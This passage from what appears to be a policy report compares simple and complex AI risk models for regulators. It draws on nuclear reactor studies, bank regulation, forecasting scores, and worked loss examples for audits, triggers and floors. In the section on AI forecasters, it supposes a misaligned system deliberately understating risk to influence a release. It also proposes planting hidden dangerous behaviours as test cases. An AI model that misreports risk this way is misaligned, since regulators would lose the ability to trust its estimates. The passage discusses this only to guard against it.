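Correlation makes this worse. If an attack has three independent stages and each succeeds 10% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 0.1% of the time. But if all three stages depend on the same skill, so that an attacker who passes the first always passes the others, the attack succeeds 10% of the time, or 100 times as often. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it.

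A modeller can estimate the correlations, but their number grows quickly. With *n* parameters there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters give 10 pairs and ten give 45. Experts would have to supply most of these values too, and their errors could outweigh the benefit of including the correlations. Jackson and colleagues see this as a strong practical argument for using few parameters. The correlation still exists when the model is shorter, but an expert who estimates the chance of the whole attack directly can at least allow for it.

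Participants at the workshop also raised a problem that affects both simple and complex models. A model that adds up the harm from a chosen set of scenarios leaves out the harm from all others. Participants thought many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds. A lower bound can help show which safeguard matters most, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

Nobody can validate a whole model of catastrophe, but researchers can test some of its parts. Jackson and colleagues call this partial validation, and their main example is the uplift study, an experiment that measures how much an AI system helps people do something dangerous. For example, a model might include the assumption that an AI system raises novices' chance of breaking into a test network from 10% to 30%. Researchers could give 200 novices the task and let a random half use the system. If 12 of the 100 with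 the system succeed, and 10 of the 100 without it, the assumption of 30% is almost certainly too high for novices like these. The experiment can't show how many criminals would try, or whether the model omits another route to the same harm.

Researchers can test each estimate in a detailed model separately. This partial validation is an advantage that the theory of bias and variance leaves out. Modellers can also vary each estimate to see how much the result changes, which shows where new evidence would be most useful. Jackson and colleagues warn that a stable result isn't necessarily correct.

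Workshop participants increasingly agreed that regulators should use several models instead of looking for the best one. Similar results from models with different assumptions should raise confidence in those results, while differences show which assumptions matter. Even if the models' estimates of yearly damage vary widely, they might all show that one safeguard would reduce it more than another.

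Weather forecasters combine models this way and give more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk models have no such record, so their weights would again depend on judgement. Agreement among the models is also weak evidence if they all rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

### A reactor study that nobody could validate

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. They couldn't calculate the frequency of meltdowns in large commercial reactors from past cases, because there were none on record. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, funded a three-year study led by MIT professor Norman Rasmussen. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, one of the agency's advisers: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The final report, WASH-1400,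 came out in 1975.

Rasmussen's team combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backwards from a system's failure to the broken parts or human errors that could cause it. The team estimated a probability for each step and combined them. In an invented case, a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, and the reactor melts down if both of its backup pumps then fail. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, a meltdown happens once in 10 million years. If whatever disables one pump always disables the other, it happens once in 100,000 years.

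This was a practical concern, because in 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged the cables of many safety systems at once. WASH-1400 estimated the overall chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over as regulator, asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain it had understated the uncertainty, partly because it handled shared causes of failure badly. They also called the study "inscrutable" because readers could hardly follow any calculation from start to finish. Lewis agreed on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right without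 anyone being able to measure it.

Other experts thought they knew the direction of the error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, argues that the study was probably quite pessimistic, and that if it did understate the risk, it did so by a factor of less than four. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group, criticises reactor risk assessments as too optimistic. It says they assume that ageing does no damage, that reactor vessels never fail and that workers make fewer mistakes than experience shows.

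In January 1979 the Commission's chairman told Congress that it did not regard the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable and had withdrawn any endorsement of the study's reassuring executive summary (Hendrie, 1979). But the Commission still let its staff use the study's method to compare designs and kinds of accident, where the data were good enough.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk. *The Reactor Safety Study*, an account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, describes how the accident revived the method, which had regained an important place in regulation by 1982.

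Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the regulator was neglecting these findings, so the match was not a product of hindsight, although a single accident that fits a long list of possibilities could still be a coincidence. Their complaint is the best evidence that a detailed model can be useful before anyone validates it, because WASH-1400 directed attention to the right weaknesses when nobody could trust its total risk estimate.

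The total is still hard to check. American commercial reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown. At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by now is about 22%, so the record doesn't rule out that rate, though one per 5,000 would fit it better. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines such probabilities with engineering judgement, and in 1989 it set up a committee of outside reviewers for the study that updated WASH-1400.

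Engineers know which parts a reactor has, and pumps and valves fail often enough to provide data on many of the steps that lead to an accident. But Jackson and colleagues stress that AI systems are harder to analyse step by step, because they have many uses and can fail in ways that nobody listed. Criminals also adapt to defences. A model of AI risk may therefore need longer than WASH-1400 did to become useful, and it will be less useful still if outsiders can't follow it.

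### What a simple rule misses

The case against simple models is strongest when harm has a cause that the model doesn't cover. Aikman and colleagues built a decision tree with four questions about a bank's capital and funding. It flagged 82% of the banks that later failed and half of those that survived. The tree flagged the Swiss bank UBS at the first question because the bank's leverage ratio was only 1.7%. But it passed the American bank Wachovia. Wachovia's leverage ratio was a healthy 5.6%, and the danger came from its risky mortgages, which none of the four questions covered. Analysts who looked at what Wachovia owned could have seen the problem.

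Fixed rules can also fail in the most dangerous cases. Aikman and colleagues simulated losses on company loans using default records from 1920 to 2011, then compared fixed capital requirements with ones that a model recalculated from the previous five years. For a typical bank's whole portfolio, the fixed rules always required enough capital, while the model's requirement fell short about 1% of the time, ten times as often as intended, because past crises dropped out of its five-year window too quickly. For the riskiest class of loans, however, the Basel I rule fell short 30% of the time and the model's requirement only 6%, because the model required two to three times as much capital for those loans.

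AI systems change much faster than company loans do, so a rule about them can go out of date quickly. A rule with fixed weights has no statistical variance, but its bias grows as conditions change from those in which it was written. A compute threshold misses a growing number of dangerous systems as training becomes more efficient. A checklist written when AI systems only answered questions might not cover whether a system can run programs or spend money.

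A complex model can take in new kinds of evidence, but it doesn't update itself unless somebody designs it to. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models are also snapshots of a typical attack on a typical defender. They suggest revising a model whenever something important changes, such as when a much more capable system comes out or a new type of attack appears, as well as at fixed intervals. That favours models that people can revise quickly. A short public rule is easy to rewrite, but if it is part of a law, legislators may take years to change it.

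### AI systems as forecasters

Instead of choosing between formulas, a regulator might ask an AI system for a probability. Such a model would be fully opaque, but it might still forecast well. Jackson and colleagues accept that AI systems may match or beat human forecasters in some settings. They cite ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares forecasts by people and AI systems, but note that such benchmarks have not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

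Even an excellent record on questions that resolve within months would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting catastrophes, partly because very small probabilities get almost the same score unless the event happens. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When it doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.00000001, both very close to the perfect score of 0. A forecaster who put the risk 100 times too low would not be penalized until the event occurred. Even 100 questions might not expose the error, because if 100 independent events each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be a 37% chance that none of them did.

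Forecasters also improve through feedback, and they can often start from polls, prices or the frequency of similar events. They have none of these for an unprecedented catastrophe. Human forecasters face this difficulty too, so matching them would not show that an AI system can predict a catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted whether even very good general forecasters could estimate, for instance, how much a given AI skill would help at one stage of a cyber attack.

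AI forecasters may be more useful for estimating risk-model inputs that researchers can soon check, such as the number of ransomware attacks in the next three months. A good record on these would justify some trust in the inputs, but not in the model's total risk estimate.

The system that estimates the risk may also share the faults of the system it assesses. If both were trained on similar text and in similar ways, they may overlook the same dangers. A misaligned system might recognise that its answer will influence a release and deliberately give a low figure. The lower estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts aren't evidence of an intent to mislead, but a regulator would need to rule out deliberate understatement before relying on such figures.

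Using AI systems from several developers would help if their errors differed. Jackson and colleagues cite research by Selby and colleagues, who found that language models gave inconsistent estimates and were biased towards situations that appear often in their training data. A regulator can tell from inconsistent estimates that something is wrong, but could miss a bias that all the systems share, because their estimates may agree.

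A regulator could also have the AI systems predict the results of uplift studies before publication, and drop the systems that regularly predict too little harm. This would catch a system that understates every danger, but not one that answers honestly when researchers can check the result and understates only the risk of a catastrophe.

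## How should a regulator choose between two models?

A regulator has to choose between two risk models even if nobody can show which one better predicts a catastrophe. Economists have studied a version of this choice in which the regulator oversees a firm that knows its own model far better than the regulator does. Their result favours complex models, but only under conditions that an AI regulator can't take for granted.

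### A regulator with a partial view

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) describes a game between a regulator and a firm. The firm wants its model to be as accurate as possible, while the regulator wants something slightly different, such as extra caution about a recession. The firm's model is too complex or too secret for the regulator to see in full, so the regulator sees only a summary of how the model's output varies with a few chosen facts.

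The regulator has two options. It can allow only models simple enough to see in full, and dictate every number in them. Or it can allow any model, dictate what the summary looks like, and leave the rest to the firm.

In an invented example, the number of danger points an AI system should get depends only on whether it can run programs and whether it has internet access. Half of all systems have each feature, independently of the other. The regulator thinks that running programs should add 10 points and internet access 6. The firm agrees about the 10 but would add only 4 for internet access. The regulator's summary covers the average rating and the effect of running programs.

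A simple model that uses only program-running ignores internet access, so every rating is 3 points too high or too low, a squared error of 9. The firm's complex model gives 2 points too few for internet access. Once the regulator has corrected the average, each rating is off by 1 point, a squared error of 1. The complex model does better even though the firm disagrees with the regulator in a way the regulator can't see. It would still do better if the firm added anything between 0 and 12 points for internet access. But if the firm treated internet access as reassuring and subtracted a point, the squared error would be 12.25 and the simple model would do better.

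The general condition for allowing complex models is

average of (*f* − *g* − *s*₁)² < average of (*g* − *s*₂)²

Here *f* is the firm's ideal model, *g* is the regulator's, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the simple formulas that minimize each side. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary can't correct. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal model that no simple model can reproduce. Blattner and colleagues therefore conclude that allowing only transparent models is inefficient when the conflict of interest is limited and complex models perform sufficiently better.

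The choice of summary also matters. Common explanation software identifies the facts that most affect the output, which in the example means program-running, but the regulator and the firm already agree about that. A summary of the effect of internet access would let the regulator insist on 6 points and remove the error completely. Blattner and colleagues call this a targeted explainer. To use one, the regulator must know where the firm's interests differ from its own.

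### A test on credit cards

Blattner and colleagues tested both options on about 300,000 American credit files, using up to 518 variables to predict whether people would repay a new credit card. The hypothetical regulator in their study wanted to narrow the gap between majority and minority applicants' scores. The simple models and the summaries each used five variables. The table shows the gap in approval rates and the average squared error of the predictions.

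| Model | Approval gap (percentage points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, no restrictions | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 0.1142 |
| Complex, general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary | about 0 | 0.1031 |

With either summary, the complex model was fairer and more accurate than the simple ones. But the simple models were a weak comparison. A logistic regression on all the variables had an error of 0.0955, so most of the complex model's advantage came from using more variables, and little from fitting curves and combinations of variables. A commercial credit score used alone had an error of 0.1031, also lower than with the five variables. A better-designed simple model might have closed much of the gap.

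### What reverses the result

Simple models are the better choice if the firm's aims are very different from the regulator's, or if the difference is too complicated for a short summary to capture. They are also better if they are nearly as accurate as complex ones, which is common when outcomes are noisy.

Three of the assumptions behind the result are doubtful for AI. Blattner and colleagues assume that both sides know how the facts relate to the outcome. A bank regulator can learn this from years of defaults, but nobody knows how many points a model of AI catastrophe should add for internet access. They also set aside the problem of limited data, which tends to hurt complex models most. Finally, they assume that the regulator can rely on the summary, but a developer can build a model that produces a misleading summary.

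Fines for bad outcomes could reduce the need for limits on complexity. A regulator could discourage optimistic models by fining a firm whenever a harm occurred to which its model had assigned a very low probability. But a fine for a catastrophe would come too late, and the firm might no longer exist to pay it.

In the game, the regulator knows how much better the complex model is. A real regulator often has only the vendor's word.

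### Putting a price on each error

Suppose a regulator must approve or block 100 AI systems, of which 10 are dangerous. Approving a dangerous system (a miss) does society 50 units of harm, and blocking a safe one does 2. These figures are also invented.

| | Dangerous systems missed | Safe systems blocked | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 3 | 18 | 186 |
| Opaque model, if the vendor's claim is true | 1 | 9 | 68 |
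| Opaque model, if the claim is false | 6 | 9 | 318 |

If *p* is the chance that the claim is false, the opaque model's expected loss is 68 + 250*p*, which equals the simple score's 186 when *p* is about 47%. The regulator should use the opaque model if *p* is lower than that and the simple score if it is higher. So a regulator can reasonably choose the opaque model even if it thinks there is a 40% chance that the vendor's claim is badly wrong, because the gain is large if the claim is true.

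We can roughly estimate *p* from how well vendors' claims have held up. Of the six Epic models that outsiders tested, three performed about as well as the company said and three did clearly worse. That would put *p* near the break-even point, but six models from one company are a small sample, and few of the shortfalls were as bad as missing six dangerous systems out of ten.

Rudin's rule, which would allow a black box only if no interpretable model is equally accurate, doesn't account for this uncertainty. It treats both models' accuracy as known.

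### What is an audit worth?

If *p* is 30%, the opaque model's expected loss is 143, so the regulator would choose it. Now suppose an audit could reveal whether the claim is true. The regulator would use the opaque model if it is and the simple score if it isn't, for an expected loss of

0.7 × 68 + 0.3 × 186 = 103.4

The audit is therefore worth up to 143 − 103.4 = 39.6 units, nearly as much as preventing one miss. If *p* were only 5%, it would be worth 6.6 units. Its value peaks at about 62 units, when *p* is 47% and the regulator has no reason to prefer either model.

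Real audits make mistakes. If this one were right only 80% of the time, whether the claim was true or false, its value would fall from 39.6 to about 15. Most of the loss would come from the auditor rejecting true claims, which would lead the regulator to give up a good model.

An audit can also lead a firm to produce less information. In *Regulating a model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2019) study a bank that can build several risk models and choose which ones to show its regulator. If the regulator monitors the bank to find the others, the bank produces less information. An AI developer that expected an auditor to read every internal test might likewise run fewer tests that could embarrass it. Leitner and Yilmaz still find heavy monitoring worthwhile when the bank's own gain from extra information is either very high or very low, presumably because monitoring then changes the bank's behaviour less.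 A regulator could also specify a minimum set of tests, so that a developer couldn't avoid bad results by not testing for them.

### Using both models

The regulator doesn't have to choose. It could block a system whenever either model objects. If the models' errors are independent, the combined rule misses a dangerous system only when both models do, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.1 if the vendor's claim is true. That is 0.3 misses on average among the ten dangerous systems. The cost is more false alarms. The simple score blocks 20% of safe systems and the opaque model 10%, so together they block 28%, or 25.2 of the 90. The total loss is

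0.3 × 50 + 25.2 × 2 = 65.4

If the claim is false, the rule misses 1.8 systems and the loss is 140.4. The rule does better than either model alone whether the claim is true or false, so the regulator would use it whatever the auditor found, and the audit is no longer worth anything.

This depends heavily on the two models' errors being independent, though. Models that use the same benchmarks, or estimates from the same few experts, tend to miss the same systems. If their misses overlap completely but their false alarms remain independent, the combined rule loses 100.4 when the claim is true and 200.4 when it is false. In each case, one of the models alone would do better, but the regulator wouldn't know which. With *p* at 30%, the combined rule's expected loss is 130.4, still less than the opaque model's 143, and the audit is worth 27 again.

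If the claim is true, even a slight overlap makes the combined rule worse than the opaque model alone, but if it is false, the combined rule keeps its advantage until the overlap is nearly complete. Combining models therefore mainly protects against a false claim, and the regulator should look for a second model that relies on different evidence, even if it is less accurate than other candidates.

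The loss assigned to a wrongful block matters just as much. If each one counts as 2 units, the regulator could block all 100 systems and lose 180 units, less than it would lose by using the simple score. Anyone who finds that absurd must think that a wrongful block should count as more than 2 units. The next table shows the losses if each one counts as 10.

| Rule | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|
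| Simple score | 330 | 330 |
| Opaque model | 140 | 390 |
| Block if either objects | 267 | 342 |

The combined rule is no longer the best in either case, because it blocks too many safe systems. The opaque model now has the lowest expected loss unless the chance of a false claim exceeds about 73%. Two regulators who agree on every fact about the models could still choose differently if they disagree about how bad it is to delay a safe product. A regulator should publish the loss it assigns to each kind of mistake, since otherwise a dispute about values will look like a dispute about accuracy.

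### Different jobs need different models

The example covers only the decision whether to block a system. Jackson and colleagues argue that other questions may need differently built models, and that using one model for all of them could distort the answers. A model used to tell whether a system has crossed a threshold should be clear near that threshold, while a model used to choose safeguards has to represent the causes of harm accurately.

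| Job | Most important property | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which developers have legal duties | everyone gets the same answer | short public rule |
| Deciding whether to release a system | few misses at an acceptable cost | simple and complex models together |
| Choosing between safeguards | correct causes | detailed scenario model |
| Finding warning signs in test transcripts | skill with text | opaque AI system, with people checking samples |

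Repeatability matters more than accuracy in a legal trigger, because a developer must be able to work out in advance whether a law applies to it, and a court must be able to reach the same answer later. Two counts of the compute used in a training run should agree closely, but two panels of experts may not.

A model needs causal detail to rank safeguards. Suppose an attack has three stages, with success probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%. One safeguard halves the first probability, and another cuts the last to 2%. The first reduces the chance of a successful attack from 2% to 1%, and the second reduces it to 0.4%. The second is better even if the model's estimate of the number of attackers is wrong by a factor of ten, because that error changes both results by the same factor. A model can therefore rank safeguards correctly even when it is too inaccurate to estimate total damage.

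A score that predicts harm well may not help a regulator decide what to require of developers. For example, developers that publish long safety reports might have fewer accidents because they are careful. In that case, report length would predict safety, but forcing careless developers to write longer reports wouldn't make their systems safer.

### Triggers and floors

A regulator can combine a simple model with a complex one in two main ways. It can use the simple model as a trigger, to select which systems get a deeper review, or as a floor, to limit how favourable the complex model's result can be.

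Using the simple score as a trigger for the opaque model saves work. In the example, the simple score flags 25 of the 100 systems, so the regulator would run the opaque model on only those 25. But it would never run the opaque model on the three dangerous systems that the simple score misses. If the regulator blocked only systems that both models flagged, the loss would be 188.6 if the vendor's claim is true and 363.6 if it is false. Blocking every system that either model flagged would reduce those losses to 65.4 and 140.4.

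The regulator can fix this by making the trigger much more sensitive than a final test would be. Suppose a lower cut-off on the simple score catches all ten dangerous systems and also flags 60 safe ones. The regulator then reviews 70 systems, and the loss is 62 if the claim is true but still 312 if it is false, because the trigger can't correct a bad second model. Triggers suit a regulator that has a trustworthy review but lacks the resources to do it for every system.

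Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, show how much a trigger can save. In their example, a lender can use a risky lending rule or a conservative one. The regulator prefers the risky rule when the economy seems healthy, but not when the lender's data suggest a downturn. A heavy fine for every bad outcome would push the lender to the conservative rule even when the risky one was sensible, because the lender doesn't control the economy. Inspecting the lender's decision before the rule goes into use raises the regulator's payoff from 2 to 2.75, so an inspection is worth up to 0.75.

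The regulator can get the same result more cheaply by inspecting only after a bad outcome. The lender knows that the regulator would discover a bad decision and punish the lender for it, so it chooses properly from the start. Bad outcomes still happen by chance a quarter of the time, so the regulator pays for only a quarter as many inspections. This approach would suit frequent, limited harms from AI, such as fraud. For catastrophes, the regulator would need to inspect earlier, such as after a near miss or a worrying test result.

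A floor, which limits how much the complex model can improve the checklist's rating, is better protection against a false claim. Under the strictest floor, the regulator blocks a system if either model rates it as too risky, so a good result from the complex model can't clear a system that the checklist blocks. This floor would block the system in the report's opening case, which the checklist passed but the vendor's model rated as high risk. A softer floor, like the one that limits how far banks' own models can cut their capital requirements, lets the complex model improve a rating by a limited amount. For example, a good result from the complex model might cancel one checklist point but no more. This would release some of the safe systems that the checklist wrongly blocks, while limiting what a developer could gain by skewing its model.

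### Guarantees for the worst harms

Touzet and colleagues propose a different combination, based on the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries. All five use some probabilistic analysis, which estimates how likely different accidents are and how much harm they would do. They also use deterministic analysis, which is a pass-or-fail test of whether a system can survive a particular severe event, however unlikely.

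An aircraft must keep climbing if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. A nuclear plant must withstand a sudden leak of coolant even if the worst possible failure of a safety system happens at the same time. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding, goes furthest by refusing to accept probability estimates as evidence, because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead supply measurements and test results that others can check.

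Touzet and colleagues argue that AI regulation should also combine probabilistic and deterministic methods. They would use probabilistic models for most risks, but they want deterministic proof of safety for harms so severe that they think the probability must be zero.

No developer can supply such proof today, as Touzet and colleagues acknowledge. Developers train an AI system without a blueprint of how it works inside, and the system may find ways around the rules it is meant to follow. Some dangers, such as loss of control, are impossible to test directly. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems.

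Their demand for zero probability goes beyond what the other industries achieve. The engine test shows that an aircraft can survive one kind of emergency, not that it will never crash. Regulators could apply a more modest version now by testing the safeguards around an AI system instead of its inner workings. Inspectors could check on site whether staff can shut the system down within a minute, whether it runs on computers with no internet connection, and whether two people have to approve any copying of its weights. A developer that fails one of these checks shouldn't be able to make up for it with a reassuring probability estimate.

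### When should a regulator switch?

A regulator that starts with a simple model should say in advance what evidence would persuade it to adopt a complex one. The most useful evidence is a test of both models on the same cases, none of which the vendor has seen, with each type of error weighted by how serious the regulator considers it.

The test may not need many cases. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that the vendor's claim is false, so it uses the simple score. It then tests the opaque model on five systems it knows to be dangerous. The model should miss 10% of such systems if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. If the model misses exactly one of the five, the chance that the claim is false drops to 26%, well below the break-even point of 47%, and the regulator should switch to the opaque model. If the model misses two, the chance rises to 83%. Such a small test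 works only because the two miss rates are so far apart. Distinguishing a model that misses 10% from one that misses 20% would take far more cases.

No AI system is known to have caused a catastrophe, but researchers can build test cases by training a system to have a hidden dangerous behaviour and checking whether the risk model detects it. This tests the risk model on dangers that people already know how to create, and is weaker evidence about dangers that arise by accident. A regulator could also run the new risk model in the background for a year, recording the decisions it would have produced, before letting it influence any real ones.

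The pattern of errors can be a reason to switch back. Cofone and Strandburg argue that lopsided errors can reveal a conflict of interest, and that regulators can usually require firms to disclose error rates without exposing trade secrets or helping people game the model. If a developer's model misses 60% of dangerous systems but blocks only 10% of safe ones, its errors favour the developer. Cofone and Strandburg would then presume that the developer must disclose more, unless it can justify the pattern. It might be able to, since a sensible threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, but it would struggle to convince a regulator that considers a miss 25 times as bad as a wrongful block.

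A regulator should also return to the simple model, or at least reinstate it as a strict floor, if the vendor withdraws an auditor's access or changes the model without a new test. Epic's second sepsis model differed so much from the first that the earlier studies provided almost no evidence about it.
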